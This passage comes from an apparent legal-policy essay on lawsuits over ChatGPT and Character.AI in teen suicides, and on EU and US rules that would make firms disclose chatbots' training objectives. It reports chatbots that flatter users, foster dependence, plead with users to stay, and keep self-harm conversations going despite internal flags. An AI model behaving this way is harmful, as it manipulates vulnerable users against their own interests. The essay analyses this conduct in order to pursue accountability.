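The passages that the lawyers quote from the guidelines don't mention engagement. The lawyers infer that motive from the product's features, such as a memory that was on by default, expressions of sympathy, flattery and frequent offers to keep talking. They also point out that ChatGPT flatly refused to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to make it stop.

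That comparison is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, but weaker evidence of motive. The rule against quitting the conversation has an innocent explanation, because a person in distress may feel abandoned by a chatbot that says only "I can't answer that." In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a third approach, in which the chatbot would say it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. The rule is closer to Practice Fusion's pain alert than to Volkswagen's test detector because it could have helped the people it covered, so a plaintiff needs records of why the company wrote it.

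The lawyers also rely on how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed after the new rule. According to *News Alert*, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But he may have talked to ChatGPT more because his mental health was worsening for other reasons. If OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new rule across many users, the results could separate these explanations.

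The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company has to train them to follow it, and they don't always do so. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, violated the Model Spec by being sycophantic. The Raines will therefore need training records to prove that the new wording changed how ChatGPT answered their son.

### The alleged rush to release

Altman allegedly learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. Citing press reports, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. An employee is quoted as saying, "We basically failed at the process." If a jury believed the allegation about Altman, it would greatly strengthen the family's claim for punitive damages, since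 he is the chief executive.

The shortened tests are difficult to connect to Adam's death. The lawyers cite complaints from OpenAI's preparedness team, but by their own description that team evaluates catastrophic risks, which is a different subject from how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. The test method may also have mattered more than the time available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new scores for GPT-4o, which had handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time on single prompts but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

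The family's lawyers present the short schedule and the single-prompt tests as parts of one argument, but the second weakens the first. If OpenAI tested only single prompts, a longer review using the same method would probably have produced the same perfect scores. Managers who saw a score of 100% also had some reason to think the product was safe. The later result is therefore better evidence of negligence than of knowledge, unless someone had already warned the managers that single prompts would miss the problem.

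On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this over time. The timing matters a great deal because, if managers already knew this in early 2025, they left the product unchanged knowing that its safeguards could be less reliable for people who used it as Adam did.

### Evidence from after the death

Several of the quotations offered as proof of knowledge date from after Adam died. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about the update OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, two weeks after his death. Altman criticized sycophantic updates, including a March version that Adam may have used, but he did so in late April, so his criticism does not prove what he knew while Adam was alive.

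The lawyers also cite Altman's remark that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this in July 2025, and the second part was about whether such conversations should have the same legal confidentiality as those with a therapist. The remark is evidence that he knew young people were using ChatGPT this way, but it isn't an admission that he knew it was hurting them.

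In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He multiplied the number of suicides worldwide by the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT had any effect on those people.

Records from Adam's account could be more important. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. These records resemble the data about individual doctors in the opioid cases, because they concern one identifiable person instead of a percentage of users. But a sales manager had read the doctors' records, and the Raines have not shown that any person at OpenAI saw these flags. The software also scored the last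 picture Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk.

A jury would also need to know whether OpenAI recorded the scores at the time or the family's lawyers produced them later. The family had Adam's chats but apparently not OpenAI's logs. OpenAI offers access to its moderation tool, so the lawyers could have run his messages through it themselves. Scores produced that way would be evidence of what the tool could detect, but not of what OpenAI's systems had registered during the chats.

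### From recklessness to "intentional misconduct"

When the Raines first sued, their lawyer Jay Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". In October the lawyers announced that the rule changes had turned this theory of recklessness into one of intentional misconduct. They reason that a company knows the purpose of a safeguard it removes, even though it may not know what a skipped test would have found.

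That is a real difference, though it doesn't amount to a purpose to injure. The lawyers describe OpenAI's state of mind in several ways. Edelson told Futurism that the company acted "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths", which alleges knowledge. In its sections on punitive damages, the amended complaint alleges "conscious disregard", which is recklessness. None of its seven claims requires an intent to injure, so the amendment changed the story the lawyers want to tell the jury more than what they have to prove.

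Proving the new theory, that OpenAI acted intentionally, would not increase the family's compensation, but it could still lead a jury to set higher punitive damages. California generally doesn't allow punitive damages for the parents' own loss, so the parents can seek them only through the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived, which cover what he suffered before his death.

Proving intent can also make damages harder to collect. California law bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder causes willfully, so a plaintiff who proves willful harm may have to collect from the company alone. That is a minor concern with OpenAI, but it could be a serious one for a family suing a startup close to bankruptcy.

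### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had thought about suicide for several years before using it. The family's complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11.

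His history makes causation harder to prove but doesn't rule it out, because a product can be a substantial factor in harming someone who was already vulnerable. The 100 referrals are good evidence that nobody at OpenAI wanted users to die. They help the company less on the question of what it could have known, because they mean that its software repeatedly detected danger in one account and the conversations continued.

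OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* notes that OpenAI's terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Misuse usually protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. A company that bans a use has plainly thought of it, so the terms may hurt OpenAI's defense as much as they help it.

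OpenAI's third complaint, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), was that the family had quoted portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Context matters because the family's quotations come from thousands of chats. But the missing context could help either side, and jurors could not learn from even complete transcripts why OpenAI changed its rules.

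OpenAI's brief public answer on motive is that its goal is to be helpful and not to hold people's attention (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The company did not respond when Ostrovsky asked about the rule changes. In October 2025 Altman wrote that a coming version of ChatGPT could act like a friend for people who wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing". That same month the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users. A company can want more users without wanting each of them to stay longer, but jurors would probably ask to see how OpenAI pursued the goal.

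### Where the case stands

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over and barred discovery motions in the meantime, though the parties still had to discuss any gaps in what they had already handed over.

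The new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group of cases had grown to 33, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. A trial and any public ruling on whether the family can see the training records are probably some way off.

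Lawsuits over a murder-suicide provide a second route to those records. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state suit did not justify dismissing his estate's case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

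### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important chatbot ruling so far came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked extensively with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for central Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

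Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) summarized the ruling as a rejection of Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. But Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the defense again. Conway also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed, much as Judge Kuhl separated design from content in the K.G.M. case.

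The ruling decided very little about intent, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and most of the surviving claims did not require proof that anyone meant to cause harm. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury saw any records the companies had handed over, and Character.AI's later bankruptcy has put its remaining records at risk.

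### What later suits add

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in one day. According to Fortune (2025), the suits alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The internal warnings that reporters have described date from spring 2025, a year after GPT-4o's launch, so they don't support the allegation about its release. But four of the people in these suits died by suicide in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had publicly linked sycophancy to emotional over-reliance. Their families therefore have a stronger case than the Raines do about what the company knew. Their best argument concerns OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4o on sale.

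The suit by Adams's estate also alleged that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft did not immediately respond to Fortune. If Microsoft did review the release, there may be a copy of the launch file outside OpenAI. A second copy would make the file harder to lose and make it easier to check whether OpenAI's version is complete.

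Suits filed in 2026 have mostly involved new victims and courts, and have offered little new evidence of motive. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. That count may help prove how the chatbot affected Habib, but not what its developers wanted.

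The state suits are more promising because they don't depend on proving that OpenAI wanted dependent users. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims to the public, especially parents. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and build dependency. But to prove deception, they need to show only that its statements were misleading and that it had whatever knowledge each state's law requires. A safety test that contradicts a public promise could be enough evidence.

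The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. OpenAI says it works with clinicians to keep improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and guides people toward real-world help.

### The records that would settle the question

The public documents in the Raines' case include two versions of a behavior specification and OpenAI's account of a bad update, but not the reward weights, the launch memos or the options that managers rejected. The table lists the records that would do most to confirm or refute the claim that OpenAI loosened its rules to keep vulnerable users talking.

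| Missing record | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and comments on the 2024 and 2025 rule changes | A manager objected that refusals shortened conversations | Clinicians advised that refusals left people without help |
| Reward weights for the versions Adam used | A reward for longer or repeat conversations that still applied when users were in distress | No such reward, or one that excluded conversations about self-harm |
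| GPT-4o's launch memos | Staff warned of dependence or self-harm, and an executive went ahead to protect engagement | Staff raised only unrelated risks |
| A/B tests of rejected versions | OpenAI dropped a version that ended or redirected such chats because use fell | OpenAI dropped it because fewer people sought help |
| Safety tests over long conversations | Poor results before April 2025, with no fix because of the effect on use | Good results, or a prompt attempt to fix the problem |
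| Reviews of flagged accounts | Staff saw accounts like Adam's and chose to keep the conversations going | Staff never saw them, or tried to intervene |

Some entries in the last column would still hurt OpenAI. If nobody looked at the flagged accounts, the company did not know about Adam, but a jury could find it negligent for collecting warnings that no one read.

The family's lawyers would also have to match the records to dates, because OpenAI kept updating the model under the name GPT-4o. The lawyers for other plaintiffs, who asked the court to combine the cases, wrote that all of them involved the same product and "even version", but that is true only of the name. A reward signal that OpenAI added in late April 2025 could not have affected Adam, though it may matter in the case of someone who died that summer.

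The social media plaintiffs had much more evidence of this kind than the chatbot plaintiffs. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case read Meta's statements about bringing in "tweens", and the states had emails to Zuckerberg, his sworn answer about problematic use, and a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI are the New York Times's account of the version called HH, which users returned to more often, and the target of increasing daily users by 5%. Both come from reporters and date from after Adam's death.

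Chatbot plaintiffs have evidence that K.G.M. lacked. Meta's documents could not show what had made her ill, and Meta could blame videos that other people had posted. Adam's parents have a message-by-message record of what OpenAI's own model wrote to him. That record could win them compensation for a defective design even if they never learn why OpenAI rewrote its rules.

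## Laws that require companies to disclose what a system is optimised for

A legislature could require companies to keep the records that chatbot plaintiffs lack. European and American lawmakers have passed many disclosure rules for developers and platforms, but most require safety plans, warnings or incident reports. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which makes some developers write down what a model is meant to optimize, in a file the public doesn't see.

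### A file for regulators

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists what developers must document about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run inside many products. The list includes the key training choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and how much the model's parameters matter. If the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk, the developer must also document its evaluation results and, where applicable, describe its red-teaming in detail.

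If the companion chatbot firm had built a general-purpose model, a full answer would name its three reward signals and explain why it gave thumbs-up clicks half the total weight. But the annex doesn't clearly ask for reward weights. The word "parameters" might cover them, although earlier in the same list it means the numbers a model learns in training. Developers also have to give only as much detail as suits the model's size and risk.

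Developers' disclosures about what a system is optimised for are likely to be short. Many of the largest developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that includes a form for this documentation, and the form recommends about 400 words on the training process, including the objective. Its sample answer describes a model trained to predict the next word and then trained on human preferences, to align it with human values and make it more useful. That description would have fit GPT-4o both before and after OpenAI added thumbs-up data to its training, so it would not have revealed the change.

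According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as amended to July 2026, developers hand over the file only when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks. Officials must keep it confidential. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare one unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The duty also applies to the model, not the product. Suppose the companion chatbot firm licenses a model from a larger company and adds the reward for minutes itself. The larger company's file will describe its own training, which never included that reward. Under Commission guidance, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which a small firm would rarely do. Chai's method would leave even less of a record, because Chai did not retrain its chatbot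 on the engagement scores.

The file can still help a plaintiff, even in the US. The AI Act requires officials to keep their copy confidential, but that doesn't make the developer's own copy privileged. A US plaintiff can request that copy by name in discovery without having seen it, which partly solves the problem that Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". Developers who follow the code also promise to keep old versions for ten years, so her lawyers could compare what the developer wrote before and after an update.

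### Manipulation by objective or effect

The AI Act also bans some kinds of manipulation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text of Article 5. A company may not sell or use an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same "objective, or the effect" wording, covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

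The Commission's first draft covered only systems intended to change behavior. Lawmakers added "effect", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They kept "purposefully", and a company could argue that this word still requires intent. The Commission rejected that reading in its 2025 guidelines. As DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains, the AI system has to deploy the manipulative technique, but no human has to intend to deceive anyone.

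The guidelines make an exception if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That moves the dispute from what managers wanted to how careful they were, which is close to the American question of negligence. Judges may disagree with the Commission, which acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

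If the student's chatbot used guilt to keep her from logging off, the reward record would be evidence of its objective, and an A/B test would be evidence of its effect. Either could satisfy that element, but a regulator would still have to prove a material distortion, significant harm and a plausible causal link between them. In the hypothetical notification test, notifications added an average of 1.5 minutes a day, which hardly looks like a material distortion. The logs of the heaviest users would be much better evidence.

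The Commission's examples show that rewarding a system for the time people spend using it does not by itself make the system prohibited. DLA Piper reports that one prohibited system targets young users with addictive reinforcement schedules to keep them dependent on an app. But Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companion systems "designed to make users more engaged", without manipulation or deception, among those unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines therefore distinguish holding users' attention from addicting them, much as American lawyers have to.

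Disclosure can affect whether a system counts as manipulative. According to DLA Piper, the guidelines treat appeals to people's reason and emotions as lawful persuasion when they come with an explanation of the system's objectives and how it works. A firm that trained its chatbot to maximise the minutes people spend using it, but told users only that it was meant to support them, would have difficulty using that defense.

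Krook doubts that the Act will do much for someone like the student. It covers harms that build up over time, but a chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. He also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough, since some evidence suggests that such labels deepen their trust. This criticism applies less to disclosing objectives, because a user who learns that a companion was trained to prolong conversations has a specific reason to distrust it when it asks her to stay.

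The amendments of July 2026 left "objective, or the effect" in place and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. The new bans were due to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. A company breaks them by selling a system if making such material is its intended purpose. It also breaks them if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. (A business that merely uses the system must have the purpose of making the material.)

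Under the second test, training records are evidence of what a developer should have foreseen, regardless of what it intended. Lawmakers limited the test to sexual material. If they extended it to compulsive use, a regulator could ask whether training a system to maximise minutes of use made pleading messages foreseeable, without asking whether any manager wanted them.

Companies that break Article 5 of the AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets people complain to a regulator but gives them no right to compensation, so an injured user has to sue under another law.

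### What platforms tell their users

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms that recommend content to explain in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" they use, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms need not publish the exact weights or what they trained the system to predict, so users may learn little more than "we show you videos you are likely to enjoy".

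The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess risks to users' mental health every year, publish the assessment, from which they may remove confidential material, and explain the design and testing of their algorithms to regulators on request. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

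People who suffer losses because a platform broke these rules can claim compensation under the Act. They could check the platform's public explanation for contradictions against internal weights revealed in another case. But the rules on recommendations cover services that spread users' posts to the public, so they probably don't apply to private conversations with a companion chatbot.

### A refusal that counts against the company

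The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would help the student more. Liability is strict, so a claimant doesn't have to prove anyone's state of mind, and the Directive covers medically recognized psychological harm. It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so defendants can't argue that software isn't one, as American defendants often do. Member states must have the Directive in national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It can also cover an older product if a software update substantially modifies it.

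A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Suppose the student lived in France and used a version of the chatbot released in 2027. She could submit her psychiatrist's diagnosis and her chats, which include messages begging her not to go to bed. If the judge found her claim plausible, she could ask for that version's reward weights and launch tests. If the firm refused, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. She would still have to prove her injury and that the defect caused it, though the court would presume causation if her injury was typical of that kind of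 defect.

Under the American rule on lost electronic records, plaintiffs get a similar presumption only if the company meant to deprive them of the evidence. The European presumption doesn't depend on why the company failed to disclose the evidence, and it is a large change for countries that never had American-style discovery.

Other presumptions may help the claimant if the company cooperates. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. She could argue that Article 5 of the AI Act is such a rule, but courts have yet to consider this. If technical complexity makes her proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

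The Directive covers only evidence that the company has at its disposal. A firm that never measured lost sleep has no such test to disclose, so a court won't presume a defect because the firm didn't produce one. A presumed defect also doesn't prove purpose or knowledge, but that matters less in Europe, where courts rarely award punitive damages and a damaging memo is worth less money as a result.

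### What American laws ask for

No American law among the best known requires an AI company to state its training objective. The table shows what they require instead.

| Law | What the company must disclose | Who receives it | Could the student use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's social media transparency law | Experiments on 1,000 or more users, with some results | The public | Not against a chatbot; only the attorney general can enforce it |
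| California's SB 53 | Plans and test summaries for catastrophic risks; serious incidents | The public; state officials | Hardly; it doesn't cover her kind of injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; state officials | Hardly, for the same reason |
| California's SB 243 | That the companion is an AI; how the operator responds to suicidal users; yearly counts of crisis referrals | Users; the public; the state's suicide prevention office | She could sue over a violation that injured her, but would learn nothing about the reward |

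Minnesota comes closest to requiring disclosure of A/B tests. Platforms must describe the conditions of each large experiment and how it changed people's viewing of posts that users rate as high or low quality, posts that match or conflict with their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. A social media company that ran the notification test with 200,000 users would have to report the test, but not that more people lost sleep, because sleep is not among the effects the law lists.

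SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that misdescribed the reward signal of a chatbot that keeps people up at night would not break that rule, because the harm is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

California lawmakers considered regulating engagement directly. An early draft of SB 243 would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed the provision before they passed the bill in 2025. That year they also passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot if it was foreseeable that it would, among other things, put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its restrictions were so broad that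 they might amount to a total ban on children using such products.

Washington State went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as a chatbot simulating loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end a conversation. The law covers behavior that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but it doesn't require companies to disclose why their chatbots learned it. That suits many plaintiffs, because their own chats can prove a breach, but the missing explanation still matters to plaintiffs seeking punitive damages.

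### Meta's auditor

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states, which Bansal and Hendrix describe, gives an outsider far more access than any of these American laws does. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose an independent auditor. The auditor can question staff, inspect systems, and examine "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications", but not privileged material. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Otherwise the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

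According to the California Attorney General, the auditor can also raise concerns directly with the states. Meta is under a court order not to make misleading claims about its safety features, so an audit showing that a tool hardly works could lead to a new dispute. Under the settlement, the states could learn of a result like TikTok's alleged 1.4% without waiting for a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

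The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would be unlikely to see the actual data. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, argued that an independent party should measure the harm young people experience, instead of relying on Meta's account. A private plaintiff could still ask for Meta's copies of the reports, because confidentiality alone does not make them privileged, though Meta would surely object.

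The audit covers compliance with the settlement, which doesn't regulate Meta's training objectives. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) criticizes it for leaving Meta free to use behavioral data to learn how to keep people on its apps. An auditor might check that the two-hour limit works while Meta trains its feed to keep users on the app for the full two hours. EPIC also reports that the audits last five years, while ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* describes a decade of obligations. If both are right, Meta could go unaudited for half of that time.

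### Compelled speech, trade secrets and bland answers

A US legislature that copied the settlement's terms into law would face a First Amendment objection that Meta gave up by agreeing to them. The amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A reward weight is factual, but a company would dispute that it is uncontroversial when plaintiffs call it proof of manipulation.

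The Ninth Circuit ruled against two California transparency requirements in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about requiring companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies would have given those assessments only to the attorney general, on request, so courts may block a disclosure requirement even when the disclosures would not be public.

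Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A law that required them to disclose reward signals, their weights and the dates of changes would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, but one that required a company to explain how its objective might harm children would be close to the law in *NetChoice*. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets.

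Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing weights than to keeping a record of them. Competitors could copy a published formula, and people who want attention could exploit it. If Facebook had announced in 2018 that a significant comment was worth 30 likes, publishers would have learned how heavily its ranking rewarded posts that started arguments. A regulator or court-approved expert can see the formula without making it public.

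Companies may write objectives that reveal nothing, much as Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue hid the purpose of the pain alerts. Lawyers will review anything a company knows a regulator or jury may read, and "helpfulness" is a safe word. A bland statement is still useful if the law also requires the company to keep the underlying numbers. If the company writes that it optimizes for helpfulness and its training log contains a reward for minutes of use, a plaintiff's lawyers have a dated statement to contradict, and perhaps the start of a fraud claim.

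### Writing down why engagement won

Lange's fiduciary theory treats training for engagement as a possible conflict of loyalty. Lange would have developers document their decisions and separate the teams responsible for engagement targets from those that make choices affecting users, such as how to train the model. Independent reviewers would examine the training, and the developer would have to justify in writing any choice that put engagement ahead of users' interests. Audit trails would record the basis for such decisions so that outsiders or regulators could review it later.

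Lange sees no conflict of interest in optimizing on feedback that tracks users' benefit. Satisfaction scores, such as thumbs-up clicks, are an imperfect measure of users' interests, so relying on them raises a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows that the measure fails and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Optimizing on metrics tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict directly. Under this approach, the vice president in the invented red-team report, who refused a two-week fix to avoid losing 1% of minutes, would have to write down that reason.

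The government lacked this kind of record when it failed to prove that cigarette companies had rejected safer designs. It would also give honest managers a defense, since a firm could show that it had kept a feature for its users' sake. A manager acting in bad faith, though, would not write a candid reason. Lange's independent reviewers are meant to deal with this, but they would need to see the test results as well as the justification.

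Lange offers these measures as a way of organizing companies, not as a remedy for injured users. A developer that can't remove the conflict or insulate its decisions from it would have to stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks it is hard to separate engagement from what a commercial assistant is trained on with current methods, so a strict reading could require big changes to existing products. No legislature has adopted the proposal, and the developers who would have to follow it are likely to resist.

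### Three ways to keep the record

Lawmakers who want companies to disclose their objectives have roughly three designs to choose from.

| Design | Closest example | What the student would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Recommender parameters under the Digital Services Act | Notice before she signs up, and a claim to test against internal records | Companies can keep it vague, and it is the easiest to challenge as compelled speech |
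| Regulator's file | Annex XI of the AI Act | A named document to request, and officials who can check it | Officials may never ask for it, and she may not know what it contains |
| Preserved record that a court can open | Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive | The actual weights, tests and memos for the version she used | It comes after the injury, and only if the company made and kept the record |

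A public statement is the only one of the three that could have changed the student's behavior. Few people read terms and conditions, though, and a user who is already dependent may not leave because of a sentence in them. Public statements may be more useful to researchers and state attorneys general, who can compare many companies' claims and investigate the ones that look wrong.

Regulators could use a company's disclosures to find a dangerous objective before it hurts many people, but only if they have the staff to read the disclosures and the power to act. Under Annex XI they would also need to ask the right follow-up question, because a company could write 400 words on human preferences without mentioning that it had raised the weight on thumbs-up clicks from zero to half.

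A preserved record is the most useful for proving what managers knew or wanted, because a judge can match its contents to the version, the date and the claim. Under the Directive, a court can order a company to disclose such a record and penalise it for refusing, but the Directive does not generally require companies to write one. The AI Act does require documentation, but usually not from a small firm that adds its own reward to somebody else's model.

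A law could close that gap by requiring any company that trains or tunes a companion chatbot to log each change to its reward signals, including the date, the old and new weights, the tests the company considered and the person who approved the change. The company would keep the log for several years, and a court could open it under a protective order. Because the entries would be mostly numbers and names, they would be harder to make bland than a statement of purpose and less open to a compelled-speech challenge than an assessment of harm. The log would not include the manager's reason for a change, but the student's lawyers could have the person named in it testify under oath about that reason.
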